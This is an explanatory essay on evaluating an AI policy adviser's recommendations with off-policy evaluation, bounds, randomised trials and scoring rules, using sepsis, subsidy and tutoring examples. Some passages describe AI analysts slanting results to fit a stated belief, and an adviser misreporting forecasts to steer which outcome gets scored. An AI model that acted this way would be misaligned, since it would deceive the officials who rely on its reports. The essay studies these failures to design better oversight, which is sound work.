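Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a system that learned a treatment policy from 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital. They built it as follows:

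1. Divide each patient's records into four-hour periods, and sort the periods into 750 patient states using 48 measurements.
2. Divide doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible treatments.
3. Using 80 per cent of the admissions, count how often each treatment in each state led to each other state, and leave out transitions seen fewer than five times.
4. Give survival a score of +100 and death a score of −100, and compute the treatment in each state that maximises the expected score.
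5. Do this 500 times with different groupings of patients. Estimate each policy's value on the remaining admissions by weighted importance sampling, and keep the policy with the highest lower confidence bound.

The team then tested this policy on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. The median estimate of its value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. In Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton wrote that the system had been "found to predict the best treatment strategy for patients".

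The score was high enough to be a reason for caution. On this scale, a score of 84.5 implies that at most about 8 per cent of patients would die, roughly half the 16 per cent who died in hospital. The 2018 paper noted that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed.

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the AI Clinician paper, had described serious problems with this kind of evidence a few months earlier. Using the same database and a similar design, they found that one weighted estimator gave the highest score to a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. The only patients whose care matches that policy throughout are those whose doctors never thought they needed either treatment, and such patients usually survive. A doubly robust estimator scored the learned policy higher instead, but that score was inflated by the overly optimistic model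 the estimator relied on.

They also found that mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched the learned policy, but that the same pattern appeared for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will seem to save lives. The learned policy also changed when the team sorted patients into 100 groups from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26 per cent of treatments.

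Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of never treating anyone had scored higher than the doctors in most of the AI Clinician's own 500 models. They argued that the method doesn't test a policy on hard cases, because a patient's record gets almost no weight when the AI recommends something very different from what the doctors did. Deaths among the sickest patients can therefore have little effect on a policy's score if the policy disagrees with their doctors. They also rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients, and their version recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

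Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who built the AI Clinician, replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the rebuilt system was a different model trained on a different group of patients, and that one patient proves little. Both points are fair. They agreed that the score for never treating comes from the healthiest patients, but argued that their policy could not have the same bias because it gives more vasopressors than doctors do.

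That answers only the simplest version of the objection, since a policy that gives plenty of drugs can still score higher because of which patients happen to match it. According to the reply, doctors had also chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. But a treatment that doctors choose 5 per cent of the time gets a weight of about 20, and three in a row get a combined weight of nearly 8,000, so a few patients can dominate the estimate. The AI Clinician's advice may still have been good, but the records were not enough to establish that. Komorowski and colleagues themselves described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

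Later work has moved towards narrower claims. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed the AI Clinician against four clinical hazards. A review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, calls the assumption of no unmeasured confounding "rarely true" and recommends treating the outputs of most such systems as hypotheses. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds that the field has produced many policies but few prospective tests of them. Zhao also warns against being reassured by agreement among several estimators, because they share assumptions.

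In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a different sepsis model on 6,928 patients held out from its training. Its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions under weighted importance sampling (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients whose reasonable treatment options varied widely, the policy scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors' decisions. That difference could be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant.

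The team then had five sepsis experts rate the possible treatments in a set of complex cases. Following the model would have been optimal in 31.8 per cent of decisions, while unaided doctors chose optimally in 47.1 per cent. The model had a good average score but gave poor advice in the cases where doctors most needed help. Doctors who saw its recommendation did better than the model, at 56.3 per cent, because they often adjusted weak advice instead of following it. Their lead over unaided doctors was not statistically significant.

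### Ranges instead of estimates

An overseer that doubts the records are complete can drop that assumption and use partial identification, which bounds an effect within a range using only the data and weak assumptions. Manski developed much of the theory.

Suppose the ministry has run its subsidy for a year and 60 per cent of jobseekers took it. Of those who took it, 70 per cent found work, compared with 50 per cent of those who did not. A simple comparison puts the subsidy 20 percentage points ahead.

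If everyone had taken the subsidy, the people who did take it would have contributed 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to the employment rate. The other 40 per cent might all have found work, or none of them might have, so the rate lies between 0.42 and 0.82. If nobody had taken the subsidy, the people who did not take it would have contributed 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the other 60 per cent would have added between 0 and 0.60, so the rate lies between 0.20 and 0.80. These ranges overlap almost completely, so we cannot rank the two policies from these data. The effect of subsidising everyone instead of nobody is somewhere between 0.42 − 0.80 = −0.38 and 0.82 − 0.20 = +0.62. However many records the ministry collects, this range will be 100 percentage points wide and include zero.

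The ministry still has to choose, and minimax regret, which earlier favoured splitting the budget between subsidies and training, here favours subsidising only some jobseekers. Let s be the share who get the subsidy. If the subsidy is as good as the data allow, regret is 0.62(1 − s). If it is as bad as the data allow, regret is 0.38s. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at s = 0.62, where both are about 0.24. Subsidising everyone could lead to a regret of 0.38, and subsidising nobody could lead to 0.62. A possible loss of 24 points is still large, but choosing the 62 per cent by lottery would also give the ministry a randomised trial of the subsidy.

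Extra assumptions narrow the range:

| Assumption | Effect of the subsidy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −38 to +62 |
| The subsidy never costs anyone a job | 0 to +62 |
| Those who took it were at least as employable, with or without it, as those who did not | −38 to +20 |
| Both of the above | 0 to +20 |
| The two groups were equally employable | +20 |

Each assumption is debatable. For example, employers might treat eligibility for a subsidy as a sign that someone is a poor worker, in which case being eligible could prevent some people from getting a job. Only the last row gives a single number, and it depends on an assumption that few caseworkers would accept. Manski calls exact policy predictions based on such weak assumptions "incredible certitude". An adviser that reported only the +20 would be making this error, even if every calculation were correct.

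Sensitivity analysis covers the cases between these extremes. Suppose the people who did not take the subsidy would have had an employment rate within d points of 70 with it, and those who took it would have had a rate within d points of 50 without it. The effect is then 20 points, plus or minus d, so the subsidy stays ahead unless hidden differences between the groups reach 20 points. The value of d can't be determined from the data, but the ministry can ask caseworkers whether a 20-point difference is believable.

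A more common version, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how much unrecorded factors could change the odds that someone received the treatment. With the ministry's figures, the subsidy stays ahead as long as these factors change the odds by less than a factor of about 1.67. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (2023) uses this model to give guarantees that hold up to a stated amount of hidden confounding. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) computes worst-case bounds for sequences of decisions, but its estimates remain very noisy when overlap is poor.

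### Comparing a proposal with the status quo

The ministry can often learn more by asking a narrower question. Suppose the adviser proposes extending the subsidy from the 60 per cent who now receive it to everyone. Both policies treat that 60 per cent identically, so only the other 40 per cent matter to the comparison. Half of them find work now without the subsidy, and with it the share could be anywhere from none to all. Extending the subsidy would change total employment by between −20 and +20 percentage points, a much narrower range than −38 to +62.

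*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. It bounds the difference between two policies' values directly, so uncertainty about people whom both policies would treat alike cancels out. The usual approach bounds each policy's value separately and then subtracts, which includes that uncertainty. If two proposals differ for only one jobseeker in ten, their employment rates can differ by at most 10 percentage points, however little the ministry knows about the other nine. The method works with many kinds of assumption about confounding, including the marginal sensitivity model.

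The result is called a regret interval, but it compares the proposal with the existing policy instead of the best alternative. If the whole interval favours the proposal, it supports the claim that the proposal beats the existing policy. To support the claim that the proposal beats every policy on a list, the adviser would need a favourable interval for each of them, and policies that differ greatly from past practice will usually have wide intervals.

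Safe policy learning changes an existing policy only where the data support the change. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) applied it to a risk score used by judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, when deciding whether to release people before trial. The score follows a fixed formula, so people with the same record always get the same recommendation. As a result, there is no overlap, which makes reweighting impossible.

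Ben-Michael and colleagues instead consider every model of outcomes that fits the data and obeys stated limits, such as how sharply outcomes can change from one risk level to the next. They then choose the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the existing one across these models. If the ministry had offered subsidies only after 12 months of unemployment, this method might support a threshold of 11 months. It would be less likely to support subsidies from the first day, because models that fit the data could predict very different outcomes for people so far from the old threshold.

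The data came from a field experiment with 1,891 cases, in which judges saw the score in about half. When the team gave little weight to the harm of new violent crime, they found that the formula could safely classify more people as low risk. When they gave it a lot of weight, the method left the existing formula unchanged. It also left the overall recommendation on bail unchanged, because the data were too noisy to justify a change. The method limits the chance of doing worse than the status quo, provided the stated limits on the models are right. It cannot show that the status quo is good, so a ministry that starts with a poor policy and little data will probably keep it.

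### Choosing the winner, and choosing the analysis

Even with complete records, the policy that looks best will tend to look better than it is, an effect called the optimizer's curse or winner's curse. If the adviser compares 20 equally good policies, each estimated with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.9 too high on average. Its usual 95 per cent confidence interval will contain the true value only about 60 per cent of the time.

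The standard remedy for the winner's curse is to choose the policy with one set of data and estimate its value with another. The AI Clinician, for example, was the best of 500 policies on one database and was then tested on a second. This removed the winner's curse from the second estimate but not the confounding, since doctors everywhere give more drugs to sicker patients.

Analysts also choose which records to keep, which factors to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. An influential finding on public debt and growth by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff depended partly on such choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on football referees. Twenty teams found significant evidence that players with darker skin were more likely to get red cards, and nine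 did not. In a study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams reached widely varying estimates from the same data on immigration.

AI makes it easy to run thousands of such analyses. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 with four language models on three datasets, and a separate AI auditor accepted 3,303 of them as valid. The researchers told some analysts to doubt the hypothesis and others to search hard for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most determined instructions than under the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. The largest gap was in data from a randomised trial, so randomisation doesn't remove the problem if analysts can choose how to analyse the results.

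Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) showed in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that an AI adviser can slant its results without being told to. They gave AI analysts a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told them to analyse the data rigorously. Each analyst fitted 100 models over ten rounds and reported one. Analysts with opposing beliefs reported opposing results, and on immigration the gap between them was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real relationship.

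Reviewing the reports did not reveal the problem. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of the 160 reports, and in a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers passed 31. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Bertran and colleagues found only a modest effect from belief alone. The amount of searching may explain the difference. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, analysts with opposing beliefs got almost the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as they chose what to try next, and the choice of which model to report widened the gap further. An overseer should therefore ask for the complete log of analyses, since the final report contains only the model the analyst chose.

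Miao and colleagues also propose measuring how unusual a reported result is with the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme. To estimate it, AI agents run many analyses and record every result. When the team applied the m-value to the human study of immigration, 13.5 per cent of the reported analyses were among the most extreme 5 per cent of possible ones.

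The measure depends on which analyses count as plausible. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 analytical choices recovered in Bertran and colleagues' experiment fell outside their fixed list of categories, and that one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. A typical result can also be wrong. If no record contains the caseworkers' impression of how keen each jobseeker was, every analysis in the distribution will share the resulting bias.

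## What randomised trials can settle

No reanalysis can correct for impressions that caseworkers never wrote down. But the ministry can allocate the next round of subsidies by lottery, so that those impressions can't influence who receives one.

### Why a lottery reveals an average

Suppose the ministry draws lots among 3,200 jobseekers to give half the subsidy and half training. Keen people are equally likely to end up in either group, as are people with any other characteristic, recorded or not. The training group's average outcome therefore estimates what the subsidy group would have achieved with training. In Holland's notation, the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average of Y_t(u) − Y_c(u) over everyone in the trial.

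The groups may still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. With 1,600 people in each group and employment rates near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points.

The lottery shows only the subsidy's average effect. A gain of 5 percentage points could mean that the subsidy helped five people in every hundred and harmed nobody, or that it helped 30 and left 25 others without jobs they would have found through training.

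### The price of testing "beats all"

Each group in a trial is called an arm. The number of people needed per arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates under the two policies. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the policies are equally good. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, the ministry needs roughly 1,600 people per arm.

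If the adviser claims to beat 20 rivals, each of the 20 comparisons could produce a false positive. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by 20, which raises z₁ to 3.02 and the required sample to roughly 3,000 people per arm. A trial with 21 arms would therefore need about 63,000 people.

Even then, the 80 per cent chance applies to each rival separately. If every rival is truly 5 points worse, the recommendation has only about a 28 per cent chance of winning all 20 corrected comparisons. The ministry could drop the correction if it accepts the claim only when the recommendation wins every comparison. But for an 80 per cent chance of winning all 20, each comparison must be almost certain to succeed. That takes about 3,100 people per arm, so the trial would be nearly the same size as with the correction.

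Detecting smaller differences takes far more participants. If the closest rival is 1 point behind instead of 5, the corrected comparison needs about 75,000 people per arm. A trial is therefore better suited to showing that a policy's regret against a stated list of alternatives is probably no more than a few points.

When the alternatives are combinations of a few features, the ministry can run a trial with fewer participants by randomising each feature separately. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes a trial of this kind with more than 6,000 pupils in a Tennessee school district. The researchers randomised whether maths software included AI help, whether pupils had to master material before moving on, and which of two topics they practised. These choices produced eight versions, and every pupil counted towards the comparison for each feature. Ranking all eight versions would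 be harder, because equal groups would have only about 750 pupils each.

### Dropping weak arms early

An adaptive trial uses early results to decide where to send later participants. The ministry could test its 21 policies like this:

1. Assign 1,000 people to each policy, or 21,000 in all.
2. Once the results are in, keep the recommendation and the five best rivals, and drop the other 15.
3. Assign another 2,000 people to each of the six remaining policies.

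This design needs 33,000 people instead of 63,000, and the arms that are kept still end up with 3,000 each. A rival that is truly 5 points better than the others would almost certainly be kept. A rival that is only 1 point better has about an even chance, so the trial may discard the best policy before testing it properly. Other designs gradually assign more people to the arms that are doing well, which also puts fewer participants in the worse programmes.

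Adaptive trials work best when results arrive quickly. If the ministry measures employment after a year, two stages take at least two years, and the labour market may change in between. The ministry should therefore compare only people who entered at the same time. The first-stage results of the arms that are kept will also be too high on average, because of the winner's curse, and the final analysis has to allow for this. The rule for dropping arms should be in writing before the first results arrive, so that the adviser can't choose whichever rule favours its recommendation.

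### LaLonde's test of statistical adjustment

No trial can cover every policy, but a trial can test a method for evaluating other policies. If a method that uses only ordinary records gives the same answer as a trial, the ministry has some reason to trust it for policies that have had no trial. The ministry can test a language model's forecasts of trial results in the same way.

LaLonde's 1986 study used a randomised trial to test statistical adjustment. His data came from the National Supported Work programme, which offered up to 12 months of training to Americans with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners and school dropouts. The programme's managers had randomly assigned about half of the people in the evaluation to a control group. LaLonde kept the trained participants but replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, then applied the standard adjustments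 of the time.

In *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, Imbens and Xu (2024) review what LaLonde found and what later methods add. In the trial, the programme raised men's 1978 earnings by about 886 dollars. Estimates from adjusted comparisons with men in surveys varied widely and often showed large losses. The men in the surveys had earned about 14,000 or 19,000 dollars in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with 3,000 for the men in the programme, so the adjustments had to correct for a large difference.

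Imbens and Xu then applied modern methods, including doubly robust estimators, to data on 185 trained men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. They repeated the analysis after dropping people who had no close counterpart in the other group.

| Survey used in place of the control group | Effect in the trial | Unadjusted difference | Estimates from modern methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, full | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several close to the trial |
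| First survey, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | Close together, around the trial's figure |
| Second survey, full | $1,794 | −$15,204 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| Second survey, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

Trimming made the methods agree with one another, but with the second survey they agreed on a loss where the trial had found a small gain. (Both the gain and its difference from the estimates could be due to chance.)

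Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, checking for an apparent effect on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The estimate was close to zero in the trial data, but every method found a large negative effect with either survey. Estimates using the first survey had been nearly right for 1978, but since they failed this test, that may have been luck.

The methods did even worse at identifying whom the programme helped. In the trial, estimated effects for different kinds of men ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the full first survey, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and more than a quarter were negative. An adviser using these estimates to choose who should get training would have turned many men away for no good reason.

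A failure like this is a reason to distrust the method wherever people enter a programme in a similar way and the records have similar gaps. A success supports using the method only under similar conditions, since the same methods did well with one survey and badly with the other. A ministry with no trial can still run the placebo test. Imbens and Xu describe a study of Massachusetts lottery players that passed the test using six years of earnings from before the players won. They conclude that estimates can be highly credible when such checks support them.

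### Predicting the effect of a subsidy nobody had received

Statistical adjustment can evaluate only policies that some people have already experienced. Todd and Wolpin tested a way of evaluating untried policies in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003), published in final form as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (2006). In the late 1990s, Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The government randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the payments or to serve as controls.

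Todd and Wolpin built a model of how parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted it to data on the control families, and on the families that would later be subsidised, from before payments began, so nobody in the data had received a subsidy. They used children's wages to predict how families would respond to one. A family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could earn, so a subsidy has much the same effect as a lower wage.

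They then compared the model's predictions with what happened in the villages that received payments. Among children aged 12 to 15, the model predicted that 74.9 per cent of girls and 77.1 per cent of boys would attend school. The actual figures were 74.4 and 76.3 per cent. But a ministry comparing policies needs to know the effect of the subsidy, which the model predicted well only for girls. For boys it predicted a gain of 8 to 11 points, while the trial showed 3 to 7, depending on the comparison.

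Todd and Wolpin next used the model to compare programmes that Mexico had not tried. The table gives the predicted years of schooling that children complete by age 16.

| Programme | Girls | Boys | Cost per family (pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 6.29 | 6.42 | 0 |
| Actual subsidy | 6.83 | 6.96 | 26,096 |
| Payments only from grade 6, 43% higher | 6.97 | 7.07 | 25,193 |
| Double the actual subsidy | 7.30 | 7.44 | 59,956 |
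| 30,000-peso bonus for finishing grade 9 | 6.50 | 6.58 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year, no conditions | 6.41 | 6.53 | 237,000 |

Moving the money to the higher grades would increase the gain in schooling by about a quarter for girls and a fifth for boys, at slightly lower cost. An AI adviser might make this kind of recommendation. The evidence for it is better than evidence from a simulation alone, because the model had correctly predicted much of the response to a real subsidy.

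That success is stronger evidence about programmes similar to the one in the trial than about a bonus that parents would have to plan for years ahead. There is also reason to doubt the redesigned subsidy because it depends heavily on older children. For those aged 13 to 15 who had finished grade 6 but were behind in school, the model overpredicted attendance by 7 points for girls and 8 for boys, although each group had fewer than 100 children. I think the result is a good reason to include the new schedule in the next trial, and a weaker reason to adopt it nationally.

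### From a pilot to a whole country

Published trials can overstate how well a policy will work when a government adopts it. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared academic trials of nudges, which are small changes such as a reworded letter, with every trial run by two large US government nudge units. Their data covered 126 trials and 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the trials published in academic journals and by 1.4 points in those run by the nudge units.

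Scale explains little of this gap. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of it to selective publication, made worse by small trials, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. An adviser trained only on published trials would therefore predict about six times the gain that the nudge units achieved, even if every one of those trials was sound.

Some effects change with scale. If a school subsidy draws many children out of work, wages should rise for those still working, which makes leaving school more attractive. When Todd and Wolpin assumed a 25 per cent rise in child wages, the subsidy kept 85 per cent of its effect on girls' schooling and 69 per cent of its effect on boys'.

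Trials of wage subsidies have a similar problem, because participants may compete for the same jobs. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers in a town get the subsidy, 1,000 do not, and half of each group would normally find work. If employers give 50 jobs to subsidised workers instead of unsubsidised ones, the employment rates become 55 and 45 per cent. The trial shows a 10-point gain although the subsidy has created no jobs.

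The ministry can avoid most of this error by randomising whole towns. But people in one town share a labour market, so each extra person there adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per town and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between towns. With 200 people per town and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about five. A comparison of two policies then needs about 40 towns per arm, and the corrected comparison with 20 rival policies needs nearly 1,600 towns in all.

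A government can't randomise a policy that has to apply to the whole country. It can't, for example, put half of its towns in a currency union and keep the rest out. A trial may measure one part of the policy's effect, such as how households respond to a change in prices, but the government still needs a model to predict the total effect.

### Three trials of AI tutors

A policy that works in one place may fail in another. Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. The table shows them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' results are spread.

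| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| How they used the tutor | In pairs, in lessons planned and led by teachers | By choice, during required practice on a maths platform | Through access built into their courses |
| Outcome | Maths test | Maths test | Final course grade |
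| Effect | +0.26 SD after eight weeks of lessons | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the trial in Sierra Leone. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance and hired another organisation to write and run the tests. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Teachers set the goals of each lesson, wrote starter questions for the tutor and led a class discussion afterwards. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the tutor and the teachers' work.

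*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the median student in a Tennessee trial messaged the AI tutor on only a third of practice days. The gains were similar to those from the same platform without AI. The comparison group also had remedial lessons, often with other maths software. The trial therefore supports the package of required practice and an optional tutor, but gives little evidence that the tutor itself helped.

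Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that access to the tutor also reduced the university students' participation in the online course system by 0.90 SD. The 0.37 SD fall in grades comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 SD, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

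Students' level of education doesn't explain why AI tutors help in some studies and harm in others. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain among university students, and many of the instructors in that trial built tutors that coached students without giving away answers. Differences between research teams don't explain the mixed results either, since *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a researcher whose two studies pointed to a possible benefit for struggling middle schoolers and harm to college students.

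If a trial shows how the effect varies with something measurable, a ministry can adjust its prediction for it. In Sierra Leone, the effect was 0.195 SD larger for each SD of starting maths skill. For pupils who started one SD lower than those in the trial, the predicted gain falls from 0.26 to about 0.06 SD. This assumes that starting skill is the only difference that matters, but the three trials also differed in teachers, software, incentives and outcome measures. Stanford's AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), which covers 52 causal studies, warns against generalising its findings broadly across US schools.

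### Staged roll-out with a stopping rule

The most direct way to address the problem of transfer is to run the trial where the policy will apply. In a staged roll-out, the ministry introduces the subsidy in a few towns and then extends it in steps, choosing the order by lottery. Towns that are still waiting serve as the comparison group.

Before the first stage, the ministry publishes the outcome it will measure, the dates and a stopping rule. Suppose 2 points is the smallest gain that would justify the cost. The ministry could commit to extending the subsidy if the whole confidence interval lies above 2 points and ending it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes 2 points, it would keep the subsidy at its current size and collect more data.

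The rule has to allow for repeated checks. If a subsidy's true gain is exactly 2 points, checking ordinary 95 per cent intervals at four evenly spaced stages gives about a 13 per cent chance of triggering a decision by luck. Using intervals of about 98.2 per cent at each stage reduces this to 5 per cent.

A staged roll-out makes it harder to blame a bad result on a recession, because towns still waiting for the policy go through the same recession. Fixing the measure of success in advance prevents the adviser from changing it later. However, the roll-out compares the policy only with waiting, unless the ministry gives other towns a rival policy. The comparison also ends when the last town joins, so it can't measure effects that take longer to appear.

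Employers in towns still waiting for the subsidy may postpone hiring until it arrives, which would make the subsidy look more effective than it is. PROGRESA's staff took care not to tell control families about plans to include them later, but a ministry that publishes its timetable can't keep its plans from employers.

### Reusing a trial when the AI changes

A trial of an AI system tests particular versions of it, and developers may replace those versions before the results are out. In the Sierra Leone trial, students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, propose a way to use an old trial to evaluate a new version.

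Their method looks for cases in which the new version gives the same advice as a version in the trial. Suppose an AI tells caseworkers which jobseekers should get the subsidy, and a new, equally accurate version agrees with the old one on 90 per cent of them. Of the jobseekers on whom the two versions agree, 55 per cent found work in the trial. If no arm of the trial followed the new advice for the other 10 per cent, their employment rate under the new version could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. The overall rate would therefore be between 49.5 and 59.5 per cent.

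Accuracy can affect outcomes even when the advice is the same, because caseworkers may pay more attention to a system they trust. Chen and Oberst assume that, for the same advice, a more accurate version never leads to worse outcomes. Results from a less accurate version then give a lower bound on the new version's results, and those from a more accurate version give an upper bound. They also assume that when the system gives no alert or leaves the decision to a person, people act as they would without it.

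A trial that includes at least two versions can expose violations of both assumptions. For example, if people do worse under the more accurate version in cases where both versions give the same advice, the first assumption is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several versions that differ in their advice and accuracy.

They also show why better accuracy alone doesn't justify an update. In their simulated hospital, one new version predicts disease correctly in 62.5 per cent of cases, and 48 per cent of patients survive. Another is correct in only 47.5 per cent of cases, but 71 per cent of patients survive. The more accurate version alerts doctors to obviously ill patients they are already watching, while the other finds patients who benefit more from an alert.

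The method suits an AI that advises on many separate cases, because two versions of it will usually give the same advice on some of them. An AI that recommends a single national policy gives only one piece of advice, so if a new version recommends a policy that was not in the trial, the old results put no useful bounds on that policy's effects.

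## Rewarding and testing an adviser when only one outcome is seen

When no trial covers the recommended policy, the ministry can check the adviser instead of the recommendation. It might reward the adviser so that honesty earns it the most, or judge it by its past forecasts. Both methods suit weather forecasters, who can't change the weather. But a policy adviser influences which policy the ministry adopts, and therefore which of its forecasts anyone can check.

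### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome. It is proper if honesty earns the most on average, and strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. A flat fee is proper, because lying doesn't increase it, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate. The most widely used strictly proper rule is the quadratic or Brier rule, which one can write as

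S = 2p(ω) − Σp².

Here p(ω) is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and the sum runs over every possible outcome. Suppose the adviser believes the subsidy has a 60 per cent chance of meeting the ministry's employment target. An honest forecast scores 0.68 if the ministry meets the target and 0.28 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.52. Forecasting 50 per cent would average 0.50, and forecasting 90 per cent would average 0.34.

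Honest forecasts don't all get the same score, though. An adviser that is rightly 95 per cent sure of something scores 0.91 on average. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that every strictly proper rule gives a higher average score when the true probabilities are more extreme. This gives a forecaster who can affect the outcome a reason to make it more predictable.

### Forecasts that change what happens

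Forecasts can alter their own outcomes, an effect known as performative prediction. Suppose employers read the adviser's forecast for the subsidy. If it is optimistic, they take part, and the subsidy has a 60 per cent chance of success. If it predicts failure, they stay away, and the chance falls to 10 per cent. Both forecasts would be accurate once published, but the pessimistic one would score 0.82 on average and the optimistic one 0.52. An adviser paid for accuracy would therefore earn more by publishing the forecast that makes the policy less likely to succeed.

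The ministry could ask for a separate forecast for each policy, assuming it adopts that policy, and then choose the policy with the best forecast. Within each forecast, the adviser can no longer influence the outcome by changing the ministry's decision, although employers may still react to what they read. But the adviser can now influence which forecast is tested, because its forecasts affect which policy the ministry chooses and the ministry sees only that policy's outcome.

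The economist Robin Hanson proposed a version of this in 1999, called a decision market. Experts take turns revising a public forecast for each option, and the decision-maker then picks the option with the best final forecast. Each expert's pay depends only on how much they improved the forecast for the chosen option.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this fails. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

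- If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind. The expert has not improved the forecast for wind and earns nothing.
- If the expert is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance at all, the company chooses solar. The expert has corrected the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3, and expects to earn 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9.

The expert faces no penalty for the lie because nobody will test the forecast for wind. The company is left with a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

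The same problem arises with a single adviser and no market. Suppose the adviser believes that the subsidy has a 60 per cent chance of meeting the target and a public works programme has a 5 per cent chance. Its score will average 0.52 if the ministry adopts the subsidy and 0.91 if the ministry adopts public works, which will almost certainly fail. The adviser can get the higher score by falsely reporting that the subsidy has no chance, which leads the ministry to adopt public works.

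In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that no formula avoids this when three conditions hold: a single expert gives the forecasts, the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, and the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning it treats good and bad outcomes alike. Later proposals each drop one of these conditions.

### Giving every policy some chance

Chen and colleagues drop the condition that the decision-maker always takes the best-looking option. They show that a decision market can reward honest forecasts for every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, two experts who disagree only about an option that nobody will try would face the same expected payments, so no payment could make both report honestly. With a single expert, the requirement has rare exceptions, but they are unlikely to help in practice.

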